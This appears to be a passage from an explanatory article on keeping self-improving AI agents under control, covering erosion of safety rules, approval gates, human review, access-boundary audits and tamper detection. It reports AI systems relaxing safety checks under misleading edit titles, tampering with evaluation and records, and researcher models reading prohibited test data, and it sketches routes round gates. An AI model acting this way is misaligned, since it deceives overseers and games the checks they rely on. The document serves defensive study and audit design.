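Proposers that wrote freely usually weakened the check inside a rule and seldom deleted the whole rule. In the 18 loops with free rewriting, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by an average of 7.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 16.3). One proposed rewrite of `PROFILE` required the account check only when the agent was already unsure who owned the password. As the only rule, the rewrite allowed misuse in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original on the same tasks.

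### After a change of model

Lost margin causes harm when the system switches to a model that depends on different rules. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on `AUTH`. It misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs when `AUTH` and at least one other rule remained, in 9 of 40 with `AUTH` alone, and in 89 of 200 without `AUTH`. Even with final versions that were still safe with DeepSeek, Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 30% of runs using those from the greedy, split-half and veto gates, compared with 0.4% using those from the paired gate.

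The Qwen models solve only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so an operator would be unlikely to choose them for this work. With two stronger models, the corresponding gap was only 2.5 points, and the interval included zero. The risk is most realistic for an operator who moves a harness to a much cheaper model without retesting it.

So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program that optimises prompts, three times without modifying it. GEPA was free to edit the password rules, but all three final versions kept them word for word. In two of these versions, it had turned the template for the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored password. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules and caused no harm. Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one of these two versions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. Three GEPA runs with so few incidents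 are only a case study, but they show how new text can weaken an unedited rule.

### Two remedies

Freezing the safety text is the simpler remedy. In four loops with free rewriting, So and colleagues restored the original safety text in every candidate before evaluating it. None of the four final versions caused harm with DeepSeek, and with Qwen3-30B they misused passwords in 1.9% of runs. They also solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than the final versions of any other loops with free rewriting, so freezing did not visibly reduce task success there. In the operations service, freezing only `CONFIRM` kept all six loops protected and lowered task success by about 5 points.

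Freezing the text prevents edits to it but cannot guarantee that the agent follows it. In one of the four final versions, the unfrozen part gained a tip advising against "extra profile/account checks", the checks that `PROFILE` requires. Freezing also requires the operator to know in advance which sentences matter for safety.

The other remedy, the margin-aware gate in the table, tests each candidate with each safety rule removed in turn and accepts it only if misuse stays at or below 5% every time. This measures the spare protection directly but requires 30 extra runs per rule. Estimates from 30 runs are noisy, and 4 of the gate's 22 decisions were wrong acceptances. In the operations service, it kept every loop protected but lowered task success by 35 points, because it retained rules that reduced task success and were not strictly necessary. It also checks only that each rule has some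 effect, so it allowed `VERIFY` to become weaker in all three loops with free rewriting.

In a replay, a language-model judge that looks for weakened rules would have blocked all seven accepted edits that relaxed a check. It did badly on GEPA's rewrites, flagging 17, of which only two relaxed anything, and missing the change to the note template.

Of these options, freezing has the best record so far, and it follows the same logic as the rest of the boundary. The sorting test makes prompts editable because a prompt cannot change the grade of identical work. A safety rule in a prompt also counts as editable under that test, but it still needs protection because removing it barely changes the score. Where possible, an operator should replace the written rule with a permission that the agent cannot edit. For example, an agent cannot misuse another user's password if it never receives it.

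So and colleagues are unusually open about their failed predictions. They fixed their forecasts and analysis code before each round of experiments. Of 177 forecasts, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 behind the main claims, seven held. Three results were in the predicted direction but fell short of their threshold, two effects were stronger than predicted, and two gates that checked for harm did worse than predicted. The team also devised the noise-based explanation after an earlier prediction had failed to replicate, and set the GEPA forecasts after seeing related results.

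The main differences between gates are large enough to survive this. The study is weaker evidence of how often such losses happen in practice, because it covers only two environments with one kind of harm each, and in most loops the deletions were planted. Strong models also avoid many harms without any rule. In a customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes it made, even after So and colleagues had removed the sentence requiring it.

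### Binding an approval to one exact version

An approval should identify the exact bytes it covers, as the hashes in *L3M* do. Otherwise, the releaser might install something that was never approved, because the proposer revised the candidate after its test or another edit changed the files around it.

*EvoAgent* describes a fuller procedure for changes to skills:

1. The agent proposes a new skill, an update, or a patch to an exact fragment of text. It has no way to write a skill directly.
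2. The server validates the proposal and stores it.
3. The user sees every file that the proposal would write, while the model receives only a receipt.
4. If the user confirms, the server applies its stored copy. It refuses an update if the skill has changed since the agent made the proposal.
5. The server keeps one previous version so that the user can undo the change.

The refusal in step 4 catches a problem that a hash of the proposal alone would miss. Suppose an agent proposes an update on Monday, the user corrects the same skill on Tuesday, and the user confirms Monday's proposal on Wednesday. The proposal is unchanged, but applying it would erase Tuesday's correction.

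All 55 of the workflow's tests pass, including tests of concurrent writes and repeated confirmations. They show that the mechanism works as designed, but not that users read what they confirm. Careful reading matters because a skill can name plugins that the framework loads along with it, so a change to a skill can also change which tools the agent has. The workflow also keeps only one old version, so the original is lost after two bad changes in a row.

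Software teams have similar tools. A protected branch is a line of development that nobody can change directly. Edits arrive as pull requests, which the hosting service merges only after the required tests and reviews pass. Code-owner review specifies who must approve changes to which files. A build service can also sign a provenance statement, which links the hash of a finished program to the source code and the build that produced it. The releaser can then refuse any program without a valid statement for the approved source.

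In a self-improving system, an approval should lapse when somebody adds a commit to the pull request, and whoever added the last commit should not be able to approve it. The list of code owners needs an owner outside the loop. So does the test configuration, because it is often in the same repository, where a candidate could edit the check it has to pass. Merging can also combine the candidate with other recent changes, so the required tests should run on the combined version. Signed provenance shows only where a program came from, not whether it is any good.

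Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, separate the decision from the power to act on it. In their design, a favourable decision about one exact action only allows a separate service to issue a single-use grant for that action. In a self-improving system, single use would stop a proposer from reusing an old approval to reinstall a version that the operator had withdrawn. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. The trials used a small demonstration of a financial transfer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot help if another route to the same effect bypasses it.

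An approval of a harness should also name the model. In the AppWorld results, a prompt with only `VERIFY` was safe with one model and failed in 60% of cases with another. If the approval covers both the files and the model version, changing the model cancels it and the tests must be rerun.

### Releasing without a human

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* proposes that a change may go into use without a person's approval only if two conditions hold.

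The first concerns undoing the change. Let $g$ be 0 if the platform has kept the old version, so that anyone can restore it with a plain write, and 1 if the platform would have to generate a replacement and get it approved. (This $g$ is unrelated to the gain in the gate formulas.) The rule requires $g = 0$, because otherwise undoing a mistake would need approval from the same verifier that approved it.

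The other condition concerns the verifier's strength $\sigma$, which is its agreement with a trusted reference on a set of recorded runs. The measure is the Matthews correlation,

$$\sigma = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count correct approvals and rejections, and $FP$ and $FN$ count wrong ones. Perfect agreement scores 1. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0, even when its accuracy looks respectable. The rule requires $\sigma$ to reach a minimum $\sigma_{\min}$, and if nobody has measured $\sigma$, the platform refuses to release the change and records why.

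One language-model judge approved 30 of 38 good runs and 4 of 42 bad runs, which gives $\sigma = 0.70$. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00, because the errors were concentrated in a few tasks, and all four wrong approvals came from one of them. Even a verifier tested on 80 runs may therefore be much weaker than it seems.

One of the platform's own judges shows why measuring is necessary. It scored the diversity of training data and was supposed to penalise sets dominated by a few examples. Instead, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and reported no error. The same failure appeared in 9 of 37 configurations. Removing the property a judge is supposed to measure and checking whether its score changes would catch this with little effort. Rewriting the instruction as a definite limit fixed the failure. The new wording set a maximum score of 0.10 when one example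 made up more than half the data, and the judge scored within that limit in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording.

The experiments on undoing a change support the first condition. Restoring a stored prompt brought the agent's results back within their normal variation. When the platform had to generate the undo instead, outcomes differed from the original on a further 16% of tasks. But restoring the old prompt does not repair work that customers have already received, and a new version changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while it was in use. Releasing first to a small share of users would limit that damage.

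The evidence for the second condition is thinner. Weaker verifiers picked worse changes on average, but with 20 test tasks the trend was not statistically significant, and a second set of tasks showed no trend. The data also do not determine $\sigma_{\min}$, so every platform would have to find its own value.

On the platform described, the rule allows edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills to be released without a person's approval, but requires approval for changes to weights. The findings on masked deletions suggest that this is too permissive for prompts that contain safety rules. If a safety rule lowers task success, a verifier with $\sigma = 1$ for task success would approve its deletion every time. A stored copy makes the deletion easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices it. Releasing a prompt without approval therefore also requires either freezing its safety text or testing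 what the remaining rules still prevent.

### Human review at release

Requiring a person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a generic AI company whose own agents write much of its code.

They argue that a reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and so tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would have this problem. For example, in *Masked Erosion*, the proposer gave the title "Streamline credential verification" to an accepted edit that relaxed a safety check. It described another edit as skipping "redundant" identity checks. A reviewer who started from those titles could easily have approved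 both edits.

Carlucci and colleagues did not measure this effect. They worked from public documents, and a language model helped suggest the patterns they considered, so their argument is a plausible hypothesis about review in AI companies. Still, the precaution takes little effort. The release page can show the changed lines and test results first, then reveal the proposer's explanation after the reviewer has described what the edit does.

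Tests may not give the reviewer an independent check either. As agents add code, tests and documentation to a project, later reviewers and agents use that material to decide what is normal. A blind spot shared by the agent's code and its tests can then go undetected. This is another reason to keep acceptance tests where the candidate cannot edit them.

Careful review gets harder as the volume of code grows. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At 80%, Claude writes four lines for every line a person writes. If Anthropic's staff still wrote as much as before, there would be about five times as much code to review, and the same reviewing time would allow a fifth as much attention per line. If they wrote half as much, there would be about two and a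 half times as much code. The published share is not enough to determine which case is closer, or how much of the review Anthropic has automated.

Automated monitoring helps only if its results arrive in time. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic but reports roughly 30 minutes after a session, and people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week. A warning can therefore arrive after a reviewer has approved or merged a change. A self-improving system can avoid this by delaying each release until the monitor reports, since a release can usually wait half an hour.

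A good gate also reduces the human reviewer's load. The eight-day AIDE² run accepted seven of 99 proposals, so a person reviewing only accepted candidates would have had less than one a day. With a greedy gate that accepted 40% of worthless edits, the same person could have had about 40 to review over the run. Sending only surprising results to a human, as the Infinity Machine does with unusually large gains, reduces the load further but would miss a masked deletion, whose gain is usually small. Edits to safety text, permissions or the model are better reasons to ask for human review than a large gain.

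The operator of a self-improving system should also name who can withdraw a release, as well as who can approve it. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks leave several important powers without a named holder, including the power to pause or restrict a model and the job of keeping access policies up to date. They found a named role that could extend a deployment before an audit was complete, but none that could cut a deployment back. The study covers only what the companies publish, so they may have assigned these powers internally. In the example layout, the person who can withdraw a release should be able to have the releaser restore the previous version at once, without waiting for a new verdict from the gate.

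## How to audit the boundary

The example coding agent's layout specifies who should be able to write to each directory. The running system can differ from that layout if somebody adds a tool, copies a credential or lets two services share a folder. An audit first determines $W(c)$, the set of things a candidate can actually change. It then checks that the candidate itself is the only thing in both $W(c)$ and $D(c)$, the set of things the acceptance decision depends on.

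The audit has eight steps:

1. List everything that the decision reads.
2. Trace who can change each item, directly or indirectly.
3. Try a harmless write to each protected item under the candidate's identity.
4. Turn the protection off in a copy of the system and confirm that the same writes succeed there.
5. Count attempts as well as successes.
6. Compare hashes of the protected files before and after a run.
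7. Re-score the final candidate with a clean evaluator.
8. Repeat the audit after every change to tools or permissions.

### Tracing who can change what

An auditor lists what the decision reads by starting from the verdict and working backwards. In the example, the gate reads its own code and thresholds in `gate/`, the scores in `logs/` and the current version in `live/`. The scores depend on the tests and scoring code in `dev/` and `hidden/`, and on the model and budget set in `config/`. They also depend on things the layout leaves out, such as the scorer's libraries and the program that starts the scorer. Running the scorer under a tool that logs every file opened usually adds a few more items.

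The auditor traces write access in rounds, starting with the set of everything that the candidate and the proposer can write directly. In each round, the auditor looks for any component that runs code, follows settings or uses credentials from that set, and adds whatever that component can write. The auditor stops when a round adds nothing new. A scorer that only reads the candidate's answers as data and checks them doesn't extend the set, because otherwise every score would count as something the candidate can write.

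Suppose the example system has a nightly maintenance job that nobody put in the layout. It runs under the operator's account and installs the packages listed in a file in `candidate/tools/`, so that the candidate's tools and the scorer have the same libraries.

| Round | Added to what the candidate can change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `candidate/prompts/`, `candidate/tools/`, `candidate/notes/`, `scratch/` | Direct permission |
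| 2 | `config/`, `dev/`, `hidden/`, `gate/` | A package on the list can run an installation script as the operator |
| 3 | `logs/`, `live/` | `config/` holds the permissions for both |

After three rounds, the candidate can change the whole system, although every line of the layout is still correct. Only the operator can write to `dev/`, but the candidate can choose code that the operator's account will run. The operator can fix this by keeping a separate package list for the scorer in `dev/` and installing the candidate's packages under the candidate's account. The tracing then stops after the first round.

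### Why no program can trace every system

Nobody can automate the tracing for all possible systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved this for a simple model of permissions. Their model has an access matrix like Anderson's, together with commands that change it. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. In the same notation, a command that lets the owner of a directory share it looks like this:

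```
command SHARE(owner, other, directory)
  if own in (owner, directory)
  then enter write into (other, directory)
```

A system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. The proof builds a system whose matrix simulates the tape of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, so that the right enters a cell that lacked it exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety could therefore also decide whether any program will finish, which is impossible.

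An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether this candidate can ever gain write access to `dev/`. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li) shows that this question is still undecidable in general, even though it names the subject, the object and the right.

These results don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking a grammar for ambiguity. No algorithm can do that for every grammar, but people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous.

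Some restricted families of systems are also decidable. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li found and repaired a mistake in the proof that this case is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The original proof had ignored deletions, but under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. Harrison and colleagues admitted that single-operation systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specific system in the same year, and an algorithm can decide its security in time proportional to the system's size.

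A designer can also avoid the problem by fixing the set of identities and directories. The matrix can grow without limit only if commands create new subjects or objects. The example system has six identities (proposer, candidate, operator, recorder, releaser and scorer) and ten directories, so write access takes up 60 cells. If the auditor assumes that no identity ever loses a permission, each round of tracing must fill at least one new cell, so the tracing ends within 60 rounds. The assumption can cause false alarms but can't make the auditor miss a leak, because the commands only test whether rights are present.

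A candidate that could create agents with their own permissions would add rows to the matrix, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Any agents it starts should therefore run under the candidate's identity.

### Design claims and effective authority

The matrix contains only the commands the auditor knows about, and designers often overlook maintenance and recovery commands. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, found such a gap in a hardware signing device. Their preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, comes from the security company Havenlon and examines the firmware and documents of the company's own design.

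Wu and colleagues group components into trust domains. Components with a common controller count as one domain, however many boxes they occupy. Let $\mathrm{Req}(w)$ be the domains that must contribute to a route $w$ to some action. A set of domains $X$ can cause the action if there is a feasible route with

$$\mathrm{Req}(w) \subseteq X.$$

The routes include updates, recovery and overrides as well as normal use.

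The Havenlon device signs a message with a stored key. Signing normally requires five domains: a Linux computer that builds the request, a user's signature, an online service's signature, a component called the Arbiter that checks both signatures, and a security component that signs. But the Linux computer can also send the Arbiter new certificates, which determine whose signatures the Arbiter trusts. Wu and colleagues found no separate approval for this in the code they inspected. The Linux computer could therefore install certificates for keys it holds and produce both signatures itself, which reduces the number of domains required from five to three.

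| Design claim | Effective authority |
|---|---|
| The user and the online service must both authorise a signature | Replacing the certificates makes both unnecessary |
| The Arbiter makes the final decision | The Linux computer can change which keys the Arbiter trusts and then meet its conditions alone |
| The Arbiter and the security component are separate domains | Their functions are separate, but the documents don't establish who controls updates and recovery for each |
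| Release versions exclude factory and test modes | This closes those routes but leaves certificate replacement open |

The Linux computer still cannot sign without the Arbiter and the security component. The Arbiter still checks two signatures on every request, so a test that looks only for missing checks would find nothing wrong.

Human approvals can fail in a similar way. In one of the paper's constructed examples, releasing a payment requires approval from two of three approvers. If one recovery service can reset all three approvers' credentials, whoever controls it can supply both approvals.

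Wu and colleagues ask whether somebody can alter a boundary, satisfy it alone, disable it or bypass it. An auditor of the example agent would need to ask all four questions about the gate.

| Question | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|
| Can the candidate alter the gate? | It lowers the threshold in `gate/` |
| Can it satisfy the gate alone? | It supplies every score that the gate reads |
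| Can it disable the gate? | It makes the gate crash, and the releaser treats a crash as acceptance |
| Can it bypass the gate? | It copies files straight into `live/` |

The auditor should ask separately who can delete records or decide which record is official. In another of the paper's examples, two software pipelines let the same party deploy, but in one of them that party can also erase every record of a refusal.

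Wu and colleagues based the Havenlon analysis on source code and documents and did not test a device. They do not claim to have found every route, and they leave several questions about updates, debugging and recovery unresolved. They also didn't record how long the analysis took, so it is hard to judge whether repeating it after every change would be practical.

### Trying the writes

Trial writes can reveal a route that tracing on paper missed. The operator places a decoy file in each protected directory. A short script then tries to overwrite, rename and delete the decoy, and to create another file beside it. The script should also send the recorder a score for a candidate that doesn't exist. Finally, it should try to read the decoy in `hidden/`, because hidden tests need protection from reading too.

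The script has to run in the candidate's environment, so the program that starts the candidate should also start the script, in the same container and with the same environment variables. The script should try the shell, the file tools and every service that the candidate can reach. Logging in to the candidate's account from the operator's terminal is a less reliable test, because that session may have different credentials and mounted folders.

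A failed write doesn't always mean that the protection worked. The path may be wrong, or the disk may be full. The operator therefore runs the same script in a disposable copy of the system with the protection off. These might be the results for the example agent:

| Target | Protection on | Protection off | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dev/` | Refused | Succeeded | The protection works on the routes tested |
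| `gate/` | Succeeded | Succeeded | The boundary is open |
| `logs/` | Refused | Refused | The test is faulty and needs repair |

Without the copy, the auditor would have counted `logs/` as safe.

The operator should also count how often real candidates attempt a protected write. The absence of successful writes is weak evidence that the boundary holds if candidates attempted none. No protected write got past Hossain and Mahmud's write-time check in 167 cases, but the models attempted one in only 65. If the cases were independent, 65 refusals would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.5%, at 95% confidence. Counting all 167 cases would wrongly lower that limit to 1.8%. Refused attempts are also worth reading individually, because they show which tasks lead candidates to attempt protected writes.

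### Checks before and after a run

Before a run, the operator hashes every protected file and stores the hashes where the candidate can't write. Any file whose hash has changed after the run needs an explanation. `logs/` should grow during a run, so the auditor instead checks that the last hash recorded before the run still appears in the log's hash chain.

A candidate could edit the scorer, wait for its score and then restore the file, so matching hashes before and after a run do not prove that nothing changed during it. Permissions can also change and change back. Harrison and colleagues describe a command that grants a process the right to read a file and immediately removes that right, leaving the access matrix unchanged. The program that starts the scorer should therefore hash the scoring code each time it does so. It should not rely on the scorer for the hash, because an altered scorer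 could report a false one.

For the clean re-score, the operator builds the evaluator from the original source on another machine with fresh libraries. The auditor first re-scores the patches the candidate has already produced. If the tests are deterministic, the scores should match exactly, and a difference suggests a problem with the evaluator or its records.

Running the candidate again is a separate test, and its scores will normally vary somewhat between runs. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which language models act as researchers and improve both the weights and the harness of a smaller agent. Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested finished agents three times each on three sets of tasks. The standard deviation was 1.0 points for repairing software, 2.4 for working in a terminal and 0.4 for using tools and memory. A drop in score several times as large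 as the normal variation deserves investigation.

This comparison should use the original tasks, because scores can fall on new tasks even without cheating. One agent in CoEvoBench solved 42 of the 51 tasks used to compare its versions but only 22 of the 51 final test tasks. The audit confirmed no cheating in that run; the agent's researcher had kept the version that did best on the comparison tasks.

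The operator has to repeat the audit after changing a tool or permission, because one new component can connect parts of the system that used to be separate. When the candidate edits a tool for itself, the operator needs to repeat the audit only if the tool runs under an identity other than the candidate's own.

### Asking a model to find tampering

Access tests don't reveal what an edit does inside the editable surface. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested whether language models can find misleading edits by reading the code. They define harness tampering broadly, to cover edits that make a version look better without making it more capable and edits that break an integrity condition, such as the condition that no required result is missing.

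Wang and colleagues classify each case by the part of the loop where it happens and the condition that it breaks. The five roles are:

- *Execution* sets up, loads or runs a version.
- *Evaluation* turns its output into scores or judgements.
- *Selection* chooses which versions to keep.
- *Recording* stores versions, results and decisions.
- *Propagation* passes versions, records or memory to later iterations.

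The seven conditions, which the paper calls obligations, apply to any of these roles. In the table, the example for representational fidelity comes from the paper, and the others show how the obligations would apply to a coding agent.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score supports the claim made about it | Counting a bug as fixed whenever the code runs |
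| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it describes | Replacing the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it |
| Procedural integrity | An operation follows the required procedure | Retrying only the failed tasks and keeping the better result |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within their permissions | Reading the hidden tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its contents | Weakening a test that guards against cheating |
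| Provenance and source attribution | A result belongs to the right version, run and source | Giving a new version its parent's score |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | Leaving crashed tasks out of the average |

Real edits aren't labelled as tampering or benign, so Wang and colleagues planted their own. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol then inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. Each pair has one tampered and one benign edit at the same place in the code, with the same apparent purpose. The benign edits are there because an auditor could otherwise have scored well just by recognising Sol's style. People checked the quality of some of the pairs.

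In one test, with 1,765 samples, an auditor judged whether specified lines were tampering. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at 90.4%, followed by GPT 5.6 Luna at 89.6%. The other test, with 1,801 samples, is more like a real audit because the auditor has to find the tampered lines itself. Recall is the share of tampered edits that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign planted edits that it flagged. The fourth column is calculated from those two figures, assuming that 5% of edits are tampered.

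| Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags that would be right | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | 87% | $15 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | 50% | $120 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 38% | $8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 33% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | 32% | $169 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | 5% | $4 |

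The best auditor depends on how flags are handled. If people can check every flag, Sol or Opus 5 will miss the fewest tampered edits. If a flag automatically rejects a candidate, Gemini would reject far fewer benign edits, though it would miss three-quarters of the tampered ones. The fine-tuned Qwen model flagged tampered and benign edits at nearly the same rate, so its flags would be almost useless to an operator.

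### Testing the published rates

Wang and colleagues chose Luna, largely for its low cost, to audit published records of real runs. They included the three systems that had provided the context for the planted edits, along with ADAS, which writes new agent designs in code, and ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their workspaces but not their own harness. Luna flagged at least one edit in 18.3% of AFlow's iterations and 84.6% of ADAS's.

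| System | Iterations with a flag | Flags per iteration | Flags in the final best agent, on average | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown | Execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

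These are rates of flags from one model, and many of the flags could be wrong. If 5% of edits were tampered, the share of Luna's flags that were right would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.749}{0.05 \times 0.749 + 0.95 \times 0.063} \approx 0.38.$$

If the true share were 1%, 11% of the flags would be right, and if it were 20%, 75% would be. Nobody knows the true share in these systems, so we can't work out from the error rates alone how many of the flags were right.

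False positives also add up over an iteration. If each benign edit has a 6.3% chance of a flag, independently of the others, an iteration with $k$ benign edits gets at least one flag with probability

$$1 - 0.937^k.$$

This is 18% for three edits, 48% for ten and 73% for 20. Three honest edits per iteration would therefore be enough to produce AFlow's rate. A system that makes more edits per iteration would look worse even if each edit were equally honest.

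The calculation may understate Luna's accuracy. The planted benign edits closely resembled tampering and were in places where tampering would be plausible, so ordinary edits are probably easier to recognise as harmless. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the published rates count every flag, confirmed or not. AFlow and ScientistOne had only 38 flags in total, few enough to check them all by hand. For each of the other three systems, checking 100 randomly chosen flags would estimate the share of correct flags to within about 10 percentage points. Until someone does these checks, the rates are a reason to inspect the systems but not a measure of how often they tamper.

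In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, edits that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations were still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. If those flags are right, selecting by score did not remove the tampering. But harmless edits persist too, because the loop doesn't remove an edit just because Luna would flag it. A lineage can also collect more false positives over a longer run.

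The figures for roles are even less certain. When Luna had to find the planted edits, it named the correct role for only 40.2% of them and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as wrong. In AFlow, for example, 48% of the flags concerned provenance, but this could partly reflect how Luna tends to assign labels.

### Edits to a surface that the designers declared editable

In Hyperagents, 59% of the flags concern evaluation, even though the official evaluator is outside the agents' reach. Agents can also have their own evaluation code, such as the performance tracker that some Hyperagents wrote. Inflating the numbers in that tracker would not change the official score.

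Wang and colleagues would still count such an edit as tampering, because their categories depend on what the code does, regardless of the agent's intent or whether the version benefited. For a boundary audit, it matters more whether the decision depends on the edited object.

| Edited object | Does the decision depend on it? | What the edit is | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected file | Yes | Tampering through a breach of the boundary | Repair the protection and discard the affected scores |
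| File declared editable | Yes | Tampering that the layout allowed | Move the object out of the candidate's reach |
| File declared editable | No | A misleading or faulty edit | Leave it to ordinary testing |

The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its tool-use markers belongs in the middle row, because the detector relied on output from code the agent was allowed to edit. An edit to a file declared editable can therefore still be unacceptable, and a misleading edit is not always tampering.

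The published rates don't distinguish these cases, so they can't show how often a candidate altered a decision. Re-scoring the flagged versions with a fresh evaluator that keeps its own records would help. If a version matches its official score, the flagged edit probably didn't inflate that score.

### Auditing whole runs

Cheating may also leave no trace in the final code, so Xiao and colleagues audited everything the researchers did in CoEvoBench. Each researcher had 24 hours to improve an agent based on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each of the five researchers did three runs on each of five sets of tasks, for 75 runs in total. They had internet access, but the platform blocked datasets that directly contained the benchmark's tasks.

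After each run, an agent with a fixed set of instructions read the full record, including tool calls, file access, training data and network logs. It made six checks:

- whether the researcher obtained protected test material
- whether it substituted weights that the rules did not allow
- whether it trained on prohibited data
- whether it tailored the harness to particular tasks
- whether it read files outside its workspace
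- whether it interfered with the evaluation

Each check returned one of four verdicts: confirmed, blocked, not found in scope, or insufficient evidence. Separating the last two is useful because a missing log should not count as a clean result. Only confirmed violations affected the score, but the "blocked" verdict recorded failed attempts.

The audit confirmed violations in 22 of the 75 runs. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had seven each, Qwen3.8-max had six, Claude Opus 5 had two and GPT-6 Astra had none. All 22 involved access to prohibited data, and in six the researcher also trained on it. A test that covered only writes to protected files would have missed all of these, which is another reason to include reads in the trial.

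Xiao and colleagues reviewed every flag themselves, so false positives are less of a concern here than with Luna's findings. They could still have missed violations that the agent didn't flag.

Their scoring rule removes the trained weights from any run with confirmed cheating but keeps the harness. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta^*$ the submitted weights, $H^*$ the submitted harness and $T$ the test score. The reported score is

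$$\begin{cases} T(\theta_0, H^*) & \text{if the audit confirms cheating,}\\ T(\theta^*, H^*) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Xiao and colleagues justify keeping the harness by citing a code scan that found no test content or task-specific code in any submitted harness. But the scan would not detect whether a researcher that had seen protected material used it to choose a better general strategy without copying any text.

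The rule's penalty is also mild. In the 53 runs without a violation, new harnesses raised the average score by 15.7 points and training added 4.9. A researcher with similar gains would lose about a quarter of its improvement if caught. Three of the 22 runs with violations had submitted the original weights, so they lost nothing under the rule.

Xiao and colleagues also calculated the results under a stricter rule, which resets all 22 runs to the original weights and the original harness.

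| Researcher | Runs with violations | Score under the main rule | Score under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7 of 15 | 7.93 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 6 of 15 | 9.40 | 7.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 of 15 | 12.24 | 8.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 of 15 | 24.19 | 21.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 15 | 31.23 | 31.23 |

The ranking is the same under both rules, so the choice matters little for comparing these researchers. It matters more in a self-improving system, where later versions would inherit the harness that the main rule keeps. After a confirmed violation, the operator should discard the whole candidate and any descendants, then resume from the last version that passed the audit.
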